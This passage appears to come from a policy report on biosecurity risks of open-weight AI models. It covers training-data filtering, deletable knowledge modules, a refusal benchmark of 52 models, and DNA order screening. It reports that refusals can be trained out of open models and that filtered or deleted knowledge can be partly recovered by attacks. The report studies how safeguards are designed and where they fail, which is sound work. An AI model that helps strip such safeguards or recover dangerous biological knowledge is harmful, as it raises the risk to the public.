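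Nobody knows how well data filtering works on the strongest open models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and Casper and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, and the model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, though, and Casper and colleagues suspect that such details matter. They conclude that filtering can work for a whole field of science but does not seem to work for narrow topics, or for behavior such as willingness to help with harmful requests. Results are also worse for specialised models trained on biological data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful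 knowledge may persist in them after filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

### Knowledge that a developer can delete

A filtered model is also less useful to vaccine researchers, and training a second model for them would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents a solution that the software company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, the method adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time or not at all. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

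In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run yields 2^4 = 16 different models. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training text, with little effect on the model's other knowledge. The method beat filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half the training text, as might happen with real data that is only partly labelled.

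Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. But they add in a summary of the work that larger models were still better at the deleted subject than smaller ones. This matters because an attacker cares about how much the model knows, not how much more it would have known with the module in place.

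They also tested a much weaker attack than O'Brien and colleagues did, using about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth as many. They expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how much the models helped anyone carry out a task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also says that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

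A company could use modules to publish a model without its virology and offer the complete version only to approved laboratories. It would have to delete the virology module before publishing, because anyone who downloaded the complete weights could keep it. Most users would lose almost nothing, so this is probably the most promising technical compromise between the two sides. It would not fully satisfy Howard, who objected to companies keeping the full model for themselves, because the company would still decide who gets the complete version.

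### Tests of open models in 2026

The available open models are far from this ideal. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a test of 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts. A model open to the general public should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless prompts. SecureBio argues that the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable model that lacks them.

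The test measured refusals, not the quality of the answers. A higher refusal rate would also protect people less than it seems, because refusals can be trained out of an open model. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of them from gpt-oss. Refusals in an open model therefore mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them or to download a version with them already removed.

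There is less public evidence about what the strongest open models can do in biology than about what they can do in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes in July, focused on hacking. If open models trail closed models by four to six months in biology, as they do in general ability, they reached the level of GPT-5.5 between August and October 2026, but this is only an inference because the lag varies by field.

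### Skill, materials and screened orders

Defenders of open weights can reply that knowledge was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory and materials. Companies that make DNA to order can also check orders and customers' identities. Howard's proposal to secure DNA printers instead of restricting computers relies on this reasoning.

The trial supports the claim that skill is a barrier. Only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks, although they had a good laboratory, free materials and eight weeks. But growing cells, which biologists usually learn from a mentor, was easier to learn than experts had expected. More than half the people without AI learned to do it. GovAI notes that laboratory robots may also take over some of the handwork in future.

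The trial provides no direct evidence about access to materials, because the researchers supplied them. Part of the argument for controlling materials can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of getting the materials without being caught. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. A model that makes laboratory success 1.4 times as likely raises this to 0.7%. Stricter screening that cuts the chance of getting the materials to 1% then lowers it to 0.07%, well below the original 0.5%. This is why screening appeals to people on both sides. Özcan and colleagues, who want stricter rules for releasing models, also call for more rigorous screening of DNA orders.

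Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, since an attacker needs just one that doesn't. It also works better against some attackers than others. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis, which found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which others have to deter. States depend least on open weights, because they can hire experts and may have models of their own. The reply is therefore strongest for untrained people acting alone and weakest for a trained biologist who works in a laboratory, has an ordinary reason to order materials, and may need only the kind of advice a model can give.
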